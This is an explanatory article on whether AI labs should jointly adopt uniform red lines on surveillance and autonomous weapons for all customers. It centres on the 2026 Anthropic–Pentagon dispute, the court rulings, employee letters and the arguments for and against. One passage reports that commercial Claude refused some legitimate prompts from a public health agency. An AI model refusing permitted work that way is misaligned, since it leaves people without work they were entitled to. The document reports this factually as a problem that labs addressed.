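# Shared red lines: whether AI labs should jointly commit to the same usage limits for government and private customers

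## What the red lines are and how the 2026 dispute arose

AI labs that sell access to large language models set rules for how customers may use them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set out these rules in a usage policy, which customers accept when they sign a contract or agree to the terms of service. Most of the rules allow exceptions. For example, a lab may well let an intelligence agency do things that it forbids to the general public. A lab's red lines are the few uses that it says it will not permit, whatever the customer offers or demands. In early 2026 the US Department of War (the name that the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, has used since September 2025) pressed Anthropic to give up two of its red lines and, when the company refused, designated it a risk to national security. The dispute raised the wider question of whether competing labs should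 jointly and publicly commit to the same few prohibitions for every customer, including governments.

### Promises and safeguards

A usage policy is a contractual promise, and if a customer breaks it, the lab's main remedy is to end the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives this remedy for violations by the government. Until the lab ends the contract, the customer can continue the prohibited use. A technical safeguard is built into the model or the system around it. The lab trains the model to refuse certain requests, or runs a filter that blocks them, and this takes effect whether or not anyone has read the contract.

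The Pentagon's version of Claude has weaker technical safeguards than the commercial one. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed the dispute. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes, and has a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the software only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software cannot block anything. The court described the usage policy for the Department's work as "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see whether the Department follows it.

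Labs have a practical reason to build such versions. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to give the agency a model that suited its mission. Safeguards meant for the public will block some legitimate government work, so a lab with government customers comes under pressure to loosen them. As it does, the promise matters more.

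### Uniform across customers, joint across labs

A red line is uniform if it applies to every customer, government or private, even if the rest of the usage policy differs between them. It is joint if two or more labs publicly commit to it together. A red line can have one of these properties without the other.

| | One lab alone | Two or more labs together |
|---|---|---|
| **Every customer** | A lab refuses a use to all its customers, while its competitors remain free to sell it. | Labs publicly undertake together to refuse the use to every customer. |
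| **Some customers only** | A lab forbids a use to the public but permits it to a chosen agency. | Labs agree on common limits for one customer, such as the military, and each makes its own rules for everyone else. |

Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon belonged partly in the top left cell and partly in the one below it. The US District Court found that, as of January 2026, the policy the Department's platform partners had accepted contained fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Under these customer-specific terms, Anthropic permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But the policy at all times "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", so Anthropic held even a customer with looser terms to those two limits. These limits, which Anthropic set alone, are about as close to a uniform red line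 as the dispute comes.

It is less clear how firm the line was. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who negotiated for the Department, declared in the litigation that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception. Michael took this as a claim to an "approval role" in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions other than through its usage policies. But if Michael's recollection is right, the prohibition was a default that the lab could choose to lift on request, rather than a red line in the strict sense. Labs that wanted a joint version would have to decide whether to allow exceptions and who could grant them.

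### The forms a joint commitment could take

The loosest form is a set of parallel statements, which is not strictly a joint commitment. On February 26, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop the prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Two days later OpenAI published three red lines, covering the same two subjects and "high-stakes automated decisions" such as social credit systems, and added that several other frontier labs generally shared them. The wordings differ, but even if they had matched exactly, either company could have dropped its lines without breaking a promise to the other. Despite the similarity, OpenAI wrote that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's, and Amodei, in an internal memorandum that reached the press, called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

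In a signed pledge, several labs sign the same text. The best-known example dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, accepted eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In announcing its participation, OpenAI said the White House had coordinated the process. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to provide ways to identify AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on new models, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than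 any released at the time.

The sixth commitment, under which companies report their models' "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", is the closest the text comes to usage limits. A company can meet it by publishing a description, without refusing any customers.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments set no common limits on what an army or a police force may do with a model that a company has judged safe enough to release.

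Labs could also reach the same limits through their contracts, if one large customer offered them all the same terms. OpenAI says that in February 2026 it asked the Department to make the terms of its agreement available to all AI companies. Contract terms have legal force, which pledges generally lack. But each contract would be between one lab and the Department, so the labs would still have no obligations to each other, and the arrangement would not cover other customers. Common terms also need not be restrictive. The Department had already chosen its own terms, the "any lawful use" clause, which lets the customer do anything the law permits.

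In the most demanding form, labs would adopt one written standard, and a body that none of them controls would judge whether each had kept it. Some of the parts exist. The 2023 signatories promised to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards, and to let independent experts test their models. OpenAI reported on March 2, 2026 that the Department planned a working group of lab leaders, cloud providers and its own officials. But as OpenAI describes it, the group is for dialogue and has no rule to apply and no power to assess anyone.

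A more recent document is harder to classify. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both published the same joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet traffic secret. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used methods while testing unreleased models. The companies said that they had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them, and that they would move their own systems to newer, unaffected standards in the first half of 2027. The statement is a joint commitment by two competitors, and it touches on use, since both are adding safeguards to "our commercial and internal models" so that the models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

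Even so, it falls short of a uniform red line. The labs promise stronger technical safeguards, but they do not promise to refuse the use no matter who asks. They do not mention models built for government customers, and it is unclear whether "commercial" includes models like Claude Gov. OpenAI and Anthropic also issued an open letter on August 27, 2026, with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies, but it is even less relevant to shared usage limits. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks and called for collective action on defense.

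None of these documents sets usage limits for all customers, and it is unclear whether any group of labs had signed one that does by December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI probably had no joint commitment on usage when the dispute began. No such pledge appears in Amodei's refusal, OpenAI's account of its deal or the court's history of the negotiations. OpenAI would have had good reason to cite one, but it wrote only that other labs "generally shared" its red lines. These sources provide little evidence about other labs or the months that followed.

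### From the contracts of July 2025 to the rulings of 2026

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the money was for developing "agentic" systems, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, for national security missions.

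The dispute began that autumn, over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for giving its staff access to AI models. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing use "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. The demand became general policy on January 9, 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Department buys AI services.

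Michael and Amodei traded draft clauses through the winter without agreeing. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck. By Heck's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Department had other vendors who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security systems. Alternatively, the Department might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

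Anthropic refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different kind of reason for each line. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and said that where it was legal, this was because the law had not caught up with AI. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets", mainly because current models are not reliable enough. He allowed that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and offered to work with the Department on reliability research. Anthropic might therefore redraw the weapons line in time, whereas the surveillance line rests on principle. Amodei also pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it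 was essential.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department and others that depended on it. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and forbade any company doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Department described the dispute as being about who commands the armed forces, and Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular operation and had asked only to keep two exceptions that had always applied.

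Late that evening OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement with the Pentagon. According to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, Altman said that the Department had accepted human responsibility for the use of force and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance, and that the terms should extend to all labs. The contract nonetheless allows "all lawful purposes", and a source told Axios that its restrictions reflect existing law and Pentagon policy. On March 2 the parties added more explicit language on surveillance. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google had been urging their executives to stand with Anthropic, and some later filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities, which binds neither company.

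The formal designation reached Anthropic on March 4 and was narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) wrote the next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department. Michael's supporting memorandum cited Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law, its alleged claim to an approval role, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning of March 4, after the designation, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and commented, "I think we are very close here".

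Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to file in two courts because the Department had made two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The federal district court in northern California reviewed the designation made under a defense procurement law and suspended it on March 26. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the one made under a 2018 supply chain security act and declined on April 8 to suspend it. Anthropic still discussed its new Mythos model with White House officials in April, and the National Security Agency was starting to use the model, according to news reports.

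The final rulings split the same way as the earlier ones. On August 27 the US District Court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for public criticism. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the designation before it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Neither decision cancels the other because the statutes differ. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted from three earlier cases that the full court would probably grant it.

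## The case for the same red lines at every lab and for every customer

People made most of the case for shared red lines hurriedly, in the last week of February 2026, before Anthropic's deadline. They were arguing about two uses and one customer, the Department of War, but together their arguments support a broader commitment by labs to jointly refuse a short list of uses for every customer. Some of the arguments are for labs acting together and others are for covering every customer, and a reader can accept either kind without the other.

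### Why labs should refuse together

All the large labs advertise their caution. *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, an article in the online national security law journal Just Security, asked whether their commitments are real or last only until "a sufficiently large and powerful customer" comes to the table. If a lab drops a limit when the Pentagon objects, the limit was only marketing, and outsiders have reason to discount the lab's other promises about managing its own risks. A refusal is harder to fake when it costs the lab money. Amodei had written in an earlier statement that there were products Anthropic would not build "even if they would make money", and he is one of the few chief executives who have had to risk a contract worth up to $200 million on such a claim.

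The credibility argument seems right about promises a lab has already made, but it is a weaker reason to make them. A lab that never ruled out autonomous weapons, or that withdrew the promise in good time, doesn't break its word by selling to the Pentagon. Google was in that position. Its 2018 AI principles ruled out certain weapons and kinds of surveillance, and it removed both prohibitions in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has since described the company's principle as weighing benefits against harms. Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned over the company's later Pentagon deal, objects in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that a principle is something one commits to beforehand "so that you can't talk yourself out of it later". The credibility argument applies least to the labs that promise least, and it even gives a cautious company a reason to promise less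 next time.

Just Security also argued that shared limits would give labs more bargaining power. Only a few companies can build frontier models, the most capable of their time, so a customer has few alternatives. If a single lab refuses, the customer turns to another, and the refusal changes only who gets the contract. If they all refuse, the customer must accept a restricted model or use a less capable one. In February the military relied on Claude in its classified systems and had no ready replacement. A defense official told Axios, in a remark repeated by Business Insider (Lee, 2026), that the Department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

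By then xAI had agreed to the Department's terms, so the refusal could not be unanimous. But the argument only requires refusal by the labs whose models the customer would accept as substitutes, which in February probably meant Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI's model, Grok, was not a wholesale alternative to Claude, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon anyway, but thinks Google could perhaps have built a coalition with Anthropic and OpenAI if it had shown independence earlier.

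Such a coalition would be harder to build now. Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, later announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, and said that the Pentagon would "never again" rely on a single AI provider. Not all eight build frontier models, but the Department has more suppliers to play off against one another, and each is still tempted to take the contract that the others decline. The bargaining argument also doesn't apply to small customers, because a lab needs no allies to turn away a private security firm.

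### What employees asked for

The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", addressed to the leaders of Google and OpenAI, offered a reason labs might give in even if none of them wants to. The signers wrote that the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies for what Anthropic had refused, and was playing on each one's fear that the other would yield. They argued, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

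Suppose Google and OpenAI would each prefer to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but only if the other does too. If neither can see the other's negotiations, each has a reason to sign early rather than be left out, and the Pentagon gets two agreements that neither company wanted. The solution is what game theorists call common knowledge: both labs know that both will refuse, both know that they both know this, and so on. The signers hoped to create "shared understanding and solidarity". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" against letting the Department use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight.

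At 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on February 26, the letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. Lee reported 176 and 47 on February 27, and a blog post, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), gives 573 and 93 for February 28. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) puts the total at nearly 900 by March 10. The organizers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, verified the signers but let them stay anonymous. About half were anonymous when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* counted some 450 signatures. The February 28 figures are about 0.3% of Google's roughly 187,000 employees and around 1% of OpenAI's. Most of Google's staff do not work on AI, so the share among those who build the models must have been higher.

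The letter showed where some employees stood, but the uncertainty that matters is about the executives who sign contracts. Its reasoning also depended on the labs privately wanting to refuse. If one lab would rather have the contract, the others only learn from knowing where everyone stands that they will be refusing without that lab.

Turner, who was organizing inside Google during the same days, distrusted large coalitions. If several senior employees threaten to quit together, management can offer a few of them big retention bonuses. Nobody knows how committed the others are, so nobody quits. Turner therefore focused on Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Dean had posted on February 25 that mass surveillance is unconstitutional and has "a chilling effect on freedom of expression", according to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear* (2026).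 More than 100 Google AI employees then wrote to Dean, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Turner, who wrote the letter, puts the number at about 250. The employees asked Dean to "stop any deal which crosses these basic red lines", meaning surveillance of American citizens and autonomous weapons without human oversight.

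Many of those signers opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, and a footnote to the letter said so, but they left this out of the request itself to improve their chances. Turner now regrets that decision because they gave up part of what they wanted before negotiations began. Labs drafting a joint pledge would face the same pressure to settle on the narrowest text, with more parties to satisfy.

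On March 9, employees of the two companies also filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise the judge. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counted 37 signers, including Dean. The brief binds neither employer, but it may have had some effect on the government. The New York Times reported in March, as quoted by Turner, that the Google signatures had added to some officials' worry that the company might back out of military work, as it had in 2018. That year, after staff protests, Google declined to renew its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage.

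Other workers wanted more. A coalition that included Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the Alphabet Workers Union and No Azure for Apartheid urged Amazon, Google and Microsoft to reject the Pentagon's demands and disclose their contracts with the immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). In April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They wrote that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). They also asked for a standing ethics board that included employees.

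The April demand is closer to refusing a customer than to refusing a use. Turner signed that letter but thought it drew the line in the wrong place. Under a red line, the customer can still buy everything else, which is a large part of why rival companies might conceivably agree on one.

### What executives committed to

On the evening of February 26, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo that partly did what the open letter had asked. He called the dispute "an issue for the whole industry" and wrote that OpenAI had long opposed using AI for mass surveillance or "autonomous lethal weapons", and wanted people to stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions. Axios pointed out that if other firms followed, the country's leading AI companies would be taking a collective stand on government use for the first time.

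In the same memo, Altman said OpenAI was seeking its own classified contract, which would cover any use "except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments". He gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of the exceptions. OpenAI announced a deal the next day and said the contract protects all its red lines. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal and said the lines "deserved more deliberation than they got", as Nolan reported.

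This is awkward for the common knowledge argument. A rival's chief executive had made his position known, and a day later Anthropic was refusing the Department's terms without him. Knowing that OpenAI objected to the same two uses did not tell Anthropic which contract language OpenAI would accept as ruling them out. The companies were making parallel statements independently. On CNBC on February 27, Altman spoke of lines "we share with Anthropic and that other companies also independently agree with", as quoted in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026).

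When Altman announced OpenAI's deal with the Defense Department, he called on the Department "to offer these same terms to all AI companies" and said everyone should be willing to accept them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. He went further when answering questions on X, writing that OpenAI had "negotiated to make sure similar terms would be offered" to the other labs, as Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal* reported. Jeremy Lewin, a senior administration official, said that xAI had also agreed to such terms and that Anthropic had turned down the same compromise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Anthropic thought the language it was offered did too little to stop the Department from setting the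 restrictions aside when it judged this necessary.

Altman made that request to the buyer. If every lab had accepted, they would still have had common terms for one customer rather than a joint commitment.

Microsoft (2026) took a position as a company in a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order. Its lawyers told the court that AI should not be used "to conduct domestic mass surveillance" or to put the country in a position where machines "could independently start a war", and that Microsoft believed the wider industry shared these interests. Microsoft was describing how AI should be used and did not commit to refusing any customer. Its position on weapons is also narrower than Anthropic's, because a machine can choose and kill many targets without starting a war.

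Google filed no brief, although Turner had urged its lawyers to file one. Senior managers kept assuring Turner that the leadership would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. In late April, news outlets reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose", with language on both red lines that Turner reads as non-binding. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the staff's leverage now looked limited. The employees had asked for a joint refusal, but the executives between them produced a memo, a request to the Pentagon and a paragraph in a court filing.

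### Why the lines should cover every customer

Amodei's argument from reliability, unlike those above, is a reason for a lab to refuse a foreign army or a private contractor what it refuses the Pentagon. He said both uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". If a model mistakes civilians for soldiers, it will do so for any customer. Leading labs also build their models by broadly similar methods, so Anthropic's models are probably not the only ones with this weakness.

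Amodei was defending his own company's position, but people outside the company agreed with him about weapons. Employees of Anthropic's competitors who signed the brief wrote that the best available systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", in a passage reproduced in Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, wrote that no large language model "in its current form" should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, Bloomberg reported. But the employees added that there are "various ways to establish these guardrails", so someone can accept their view of the technology and still think that Congress should set the limits.

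All of these statements are limited to present technology, with phrases such as "today's technology", "currently available" and "in its current form". A pledge based on them will expire as models improve, and the labs would have to agree beforehand on a test for when it does. Their models would probably pass at different times. The first lab whose model passed would have a good reason to leave the pledge and the most attractive product to sell.

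Buyers may also face different risks from the same unreliable model. Pentagon policy requires autonomous weapons to be tested in realistic conditions before deployment. An army that spends years on such tests, and limits the model to a narrow task such as shooting down missiles, may get an acceptable weapon out of a model that would be reckless for a private contractor to use.

Reliability is the wrong basis for a red line on surveillance. A model that makes mistakes while sifting the records of millions of people will harm those it wrongly flags. Eliminating the mistakes would remove that harm but give the government an accurate file on everyone, so this red line needs a reason that does not depend on how good the model is. Protect Democracy, the advocacy group that filed the employees' brief, offers such a reason when it calls both restrictions essential "in the absence of meaningful legal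 and oversight mechanisms". This reason can expire too, but only when lawmakers act. Turner included that condition in a 25-page framework drafted for Google, under which the company could retire its limits on targeting and profiling once Congress had passed substantial legislation on them. A shared pledge covering both uses would therefore need a technical condition for lifting the weapons line and a legal one for lifting the surveillance line.

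The last argument is about equal treatment, which people in the dispute more often assumed than argued for. Just Security came closest to making the argument when it warned that if the labs gave in, "every other powerful customer" would learn that pressure works. The argument can be taken further, because one rule for every customer would also spare a lab from deciding who deserves an exception. Without such a rule, it might grant one to the US Army but perhaps not to an ally's, or to a police force but not to the data broker that supplies it. A company has little evidence for such judgments and no public mandate to make them, and it will be tempted to find its largest customers the most trustworthy.

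A uniform red line would also partly answer the Pentagon's complaint. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," Michael told CBS News. A lab could reply that it isn't judging the military, since it would refuse a bank or an ally as well. Jerry McGinn, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, raised a practical objection, telling Bond and Brumfiel that contractors do not usually tell the Department how to use their products because "otherwise you'd be negotiating use cases for every contract". But a short list that applies to everyone and is known to the customer before talks begin leaves less to negotiate than terms written for each buyer. Neither answer would satisfy an official who thinks that a private company should set no limits at all on lawful military use.

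The existing lines are also less uniform than the argument requires. Anthropic's surveillance line protects Americans, so the same wording would let a French ministry monitor the whole French population. A uniform version would have to protect either people in the customer's own country or everyone. Turner's framework partly does the latter by applying its limits on AI profiling regardless of nationality.

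Human rights groups object to the present wording even for American customers. Maddy Batt, a legal fellow at Tech Justice Law, argued in its *Statement* (2026) that Anthropic's limits permit "mass surveillance of non-citizens in the U.S." and that such "meager restrictions" must not "set the bar". Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, called the limits "a bare minimum of responsible conduct". If several labs adopted the two lines as an industry standard, uses they don't cover could come to look approved. Broader lines would meet that objection, but fewer labs would probably sign them.

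## The case for letting governments set the limits

Many people who oppose letting AI watch whole populations or choose whom to kill also oppose letting AI companies make the rules, but they disagree about who should. Officials at the Department of War and their allies argue that an elected government should answer only to the law, so a supplier should not forbid what the law permits. The physicist Max Tegmark and the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal to governments, want legislatures and treaties to impose prohibitions much like the labs' own.

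### An elected government and its suppliers

Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026, which ordered "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, focuses on speed and contains little about democracy. He told the Department of War to expect "a race for the foreseeable future" and to treat delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend). He made vendors' ability to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for buying them. He also gave a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" the power to waive any requirement not in statute.

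On that view, a lab's usage policy is one more barrier, and it could affect work that Hegseth ordered in the same document. One of his seven "Pace-Setting Projects" would develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth did not write that the agents would attack without a human decision, but a supplier with a rule about autonomous weapons would have reason to ask whether they would. Under an "any lawful use" contract, it would have no right to an answer.

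Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, added an argument about who has authority. He told Fortune (2026) that an AI company can't sell to the Department and then not "let it do Department of War things". On the night of February 26, he posted that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted "to try to personally control the US Military" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The emails between the two men became public in one of the lawsuits at the end of June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, took them as evidence that the dispute was really over who decides how the military uses frontier AI, since the Department already had access to Claude.

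Insults aside, Michael makes a serious argument. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws, and officers obey lawful orders, but nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, made the same case more carefully. By its own account, it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people" and that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

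This is a strong argument against rule by companies, but a weaker one for leaving everything to the Department. Much of what an army does with AI is secret, and voters cannot punish a use they never hear of. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Department's own lawyers are also the first to decide what is lawful. Congress can examine classified programs and refuse to pay for them, which a lab's customers and shareholders cannot do. So the argument favors elected government as a whole, and Congress was the part of it least involved in the demand made of Anthropic.

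### Certainty in operations

A commander who has built a plan around a model needs to know that it will work during the operation. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology can create a risk "even without an intent to sabotage". Suppose an intelligence unit uses Claude to sort intercepted messages during a hostage rescue, and thousands of the messages turn out to come from Americans. Whether that is "mass surveillance" depends on how someone interprets the contract. If a lawyer at Anthropic interprets it, the operation depends on a judgment made outside the chain of command. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* calls this "a private permission structure".

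The Department also maintained that categorical limits are impracticable given the realities and legal complexities of military missions, according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026). That is hard to square with a demand for certainty, because a categorical rule is usually easier to predict than a case-by-case one, and "lawful" is hardly clearer than "mass". "Any lawful use" gives the Department the right to settle the doubtful cases itself. An army may reasonably want that right, but this is again a claim to authority, and the appeal to certainty adds less to it than it seems to.

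A lab could address the practical danger by promising to keep supplying the model for some months after a disagreement, which would protect operations already under way and leave the red line in place for the future. Anthropic had no technical control over Claude Gov, so it could have done little in a dispute except end the contract, and Trump's own order gave the Department six months to stop using Claude. A notice period would not help with a model trained to refuse, which might do so in the middle of a task regardless of the contract. The Department would have to test the model for that risk beforehand, as it would any other equipment.

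### Are the uses already illegal?

Pentagon officials said they had no interest in the two uses anyway. Their spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in February that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the Department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Michael told Pirate Wires that the two issues were "red herrings".

If that were quite right, Anthropic's restrictions would have harmed the Department only by setting a precedent. Michael's complaints suggest they did more than that. According to SecurityWeek, he said that Anthropic did not want the Department to use its model to "bulk-collect public information on people", though the company disputes parts of his account. He evidently thought such collection was lawful and wanted the Department to be able to do it. Amodei worried about exactly this, because the government could buy public data and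 have a model assemble it into a picture of "the attitude and loyalties of many or most citizens". Michael found the objection hypocritical, since AI companies themselves buy databases and "scrape the internet at mass scale". He has a point about consistency, but AI companies, unlike the government, cannot put people on watch lists or in prison.

The existing limit on weapons also falls short of a ban. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and the secretary can rewrite it. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, Congress required only that the secretary notify its defense committees within 30 days of a change. Because the directive is not a statute, Hegseth's memorandum,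 read literally, also allows the Barrier Removal Board to waive it.

So the appeal to existing law applies differently to the two red lines. The surveillance line forbade something the Department thought it could lawfully do. The weapons line mostly matched current policy, and its value to Anthropic was that it would still apply if the policy changed.

### Declining the business

Even Thayer grants that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". That concession justifies most of what a red line requires, because a lab that refuses to sell a certain use is declining part of the government's business. The refusal doesn't give the lab a veto over the government, just as a shipyard that builds only cargo vessels has no veto over the navy.

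AFPI answers that Anthropic had not declined; in the institute's account, it entered military work and later objected to certain uses. AFPI argues that once a supplier becomes "materially intertwined with national-security operations", the government may treat its conditions and claims to a veto as supply-chain concerns. Anthropic replies that the two exceptions had been there from the start, and the record in the California case supports this. But the institute's distinction is useful, because an army can plan around a limit it knew of before signing and cannot easily plan around one that appears afterward. By that standard, a red line that a lab publishes in advance for every customer is acceptable, while a usage policy that it can tighten during the contract is not.

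The other reply comes from Amodei, who argues that law lags behind technology. Legislators wrote the rules on buying personal data when no agency had enough analysts to read it all, and AI models remove that limit without anyone having voted to remove it. (Which kinds of surveillance remain legal depends on the law's wording, and the labs' red lines differ on this point.) On this reasoning, a lab that keeps its limits for a few years only preserves the existing situation until Congress can consider it.

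That defense weakens with time, however. If Congress debates a limit on purchased data and votes it down, the absence of a limit is no longer an oversight, and a lab that keeps its red line is overruling the legislature rather than waiting for it to act. The lab might still be entitled to refuse, as anyone may refuse work they find wrong, but it would have to do so on grounds of conscience and could no longer claim to be filling a gap in the law.

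### When every supplier refuses

The reply that a supplier may refuse a contract works because the customer can go elsewhere, as the Department did when it turned to OpenAI. Nobody in the litigation disputed that the Department was free to choose another vendor, so "private veto" exaggerates the power of one company acting alone.

It stops being one if all the leading labs make a joint commitment. The customer then has no other supplier of a comparable product, and a handful of executives have decided, for practical purposes, what the armed forces of a democracy may do with the technology. Supporters of joint refusal like it for exactly this reason: the extra bargaining power they want is the veto that AFPI fears. One cannot claim the first and deny the second. (Whether competitors may lawfully agree on such a thing is a separate matter, for antitrust law.)

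Hegseth's memorandum left the Department unnecessarily exposed to a joint refusal by AI labs. He ordered "modular" systems whose parts officials can swap at commercial speed, which is good protection if one vendor refuses but doesn't help if the whole industry does. He also insisted on models no more than 30 days old, which rules out the obvious substitute, an older or openly published model that the military could run without any lab's permission.

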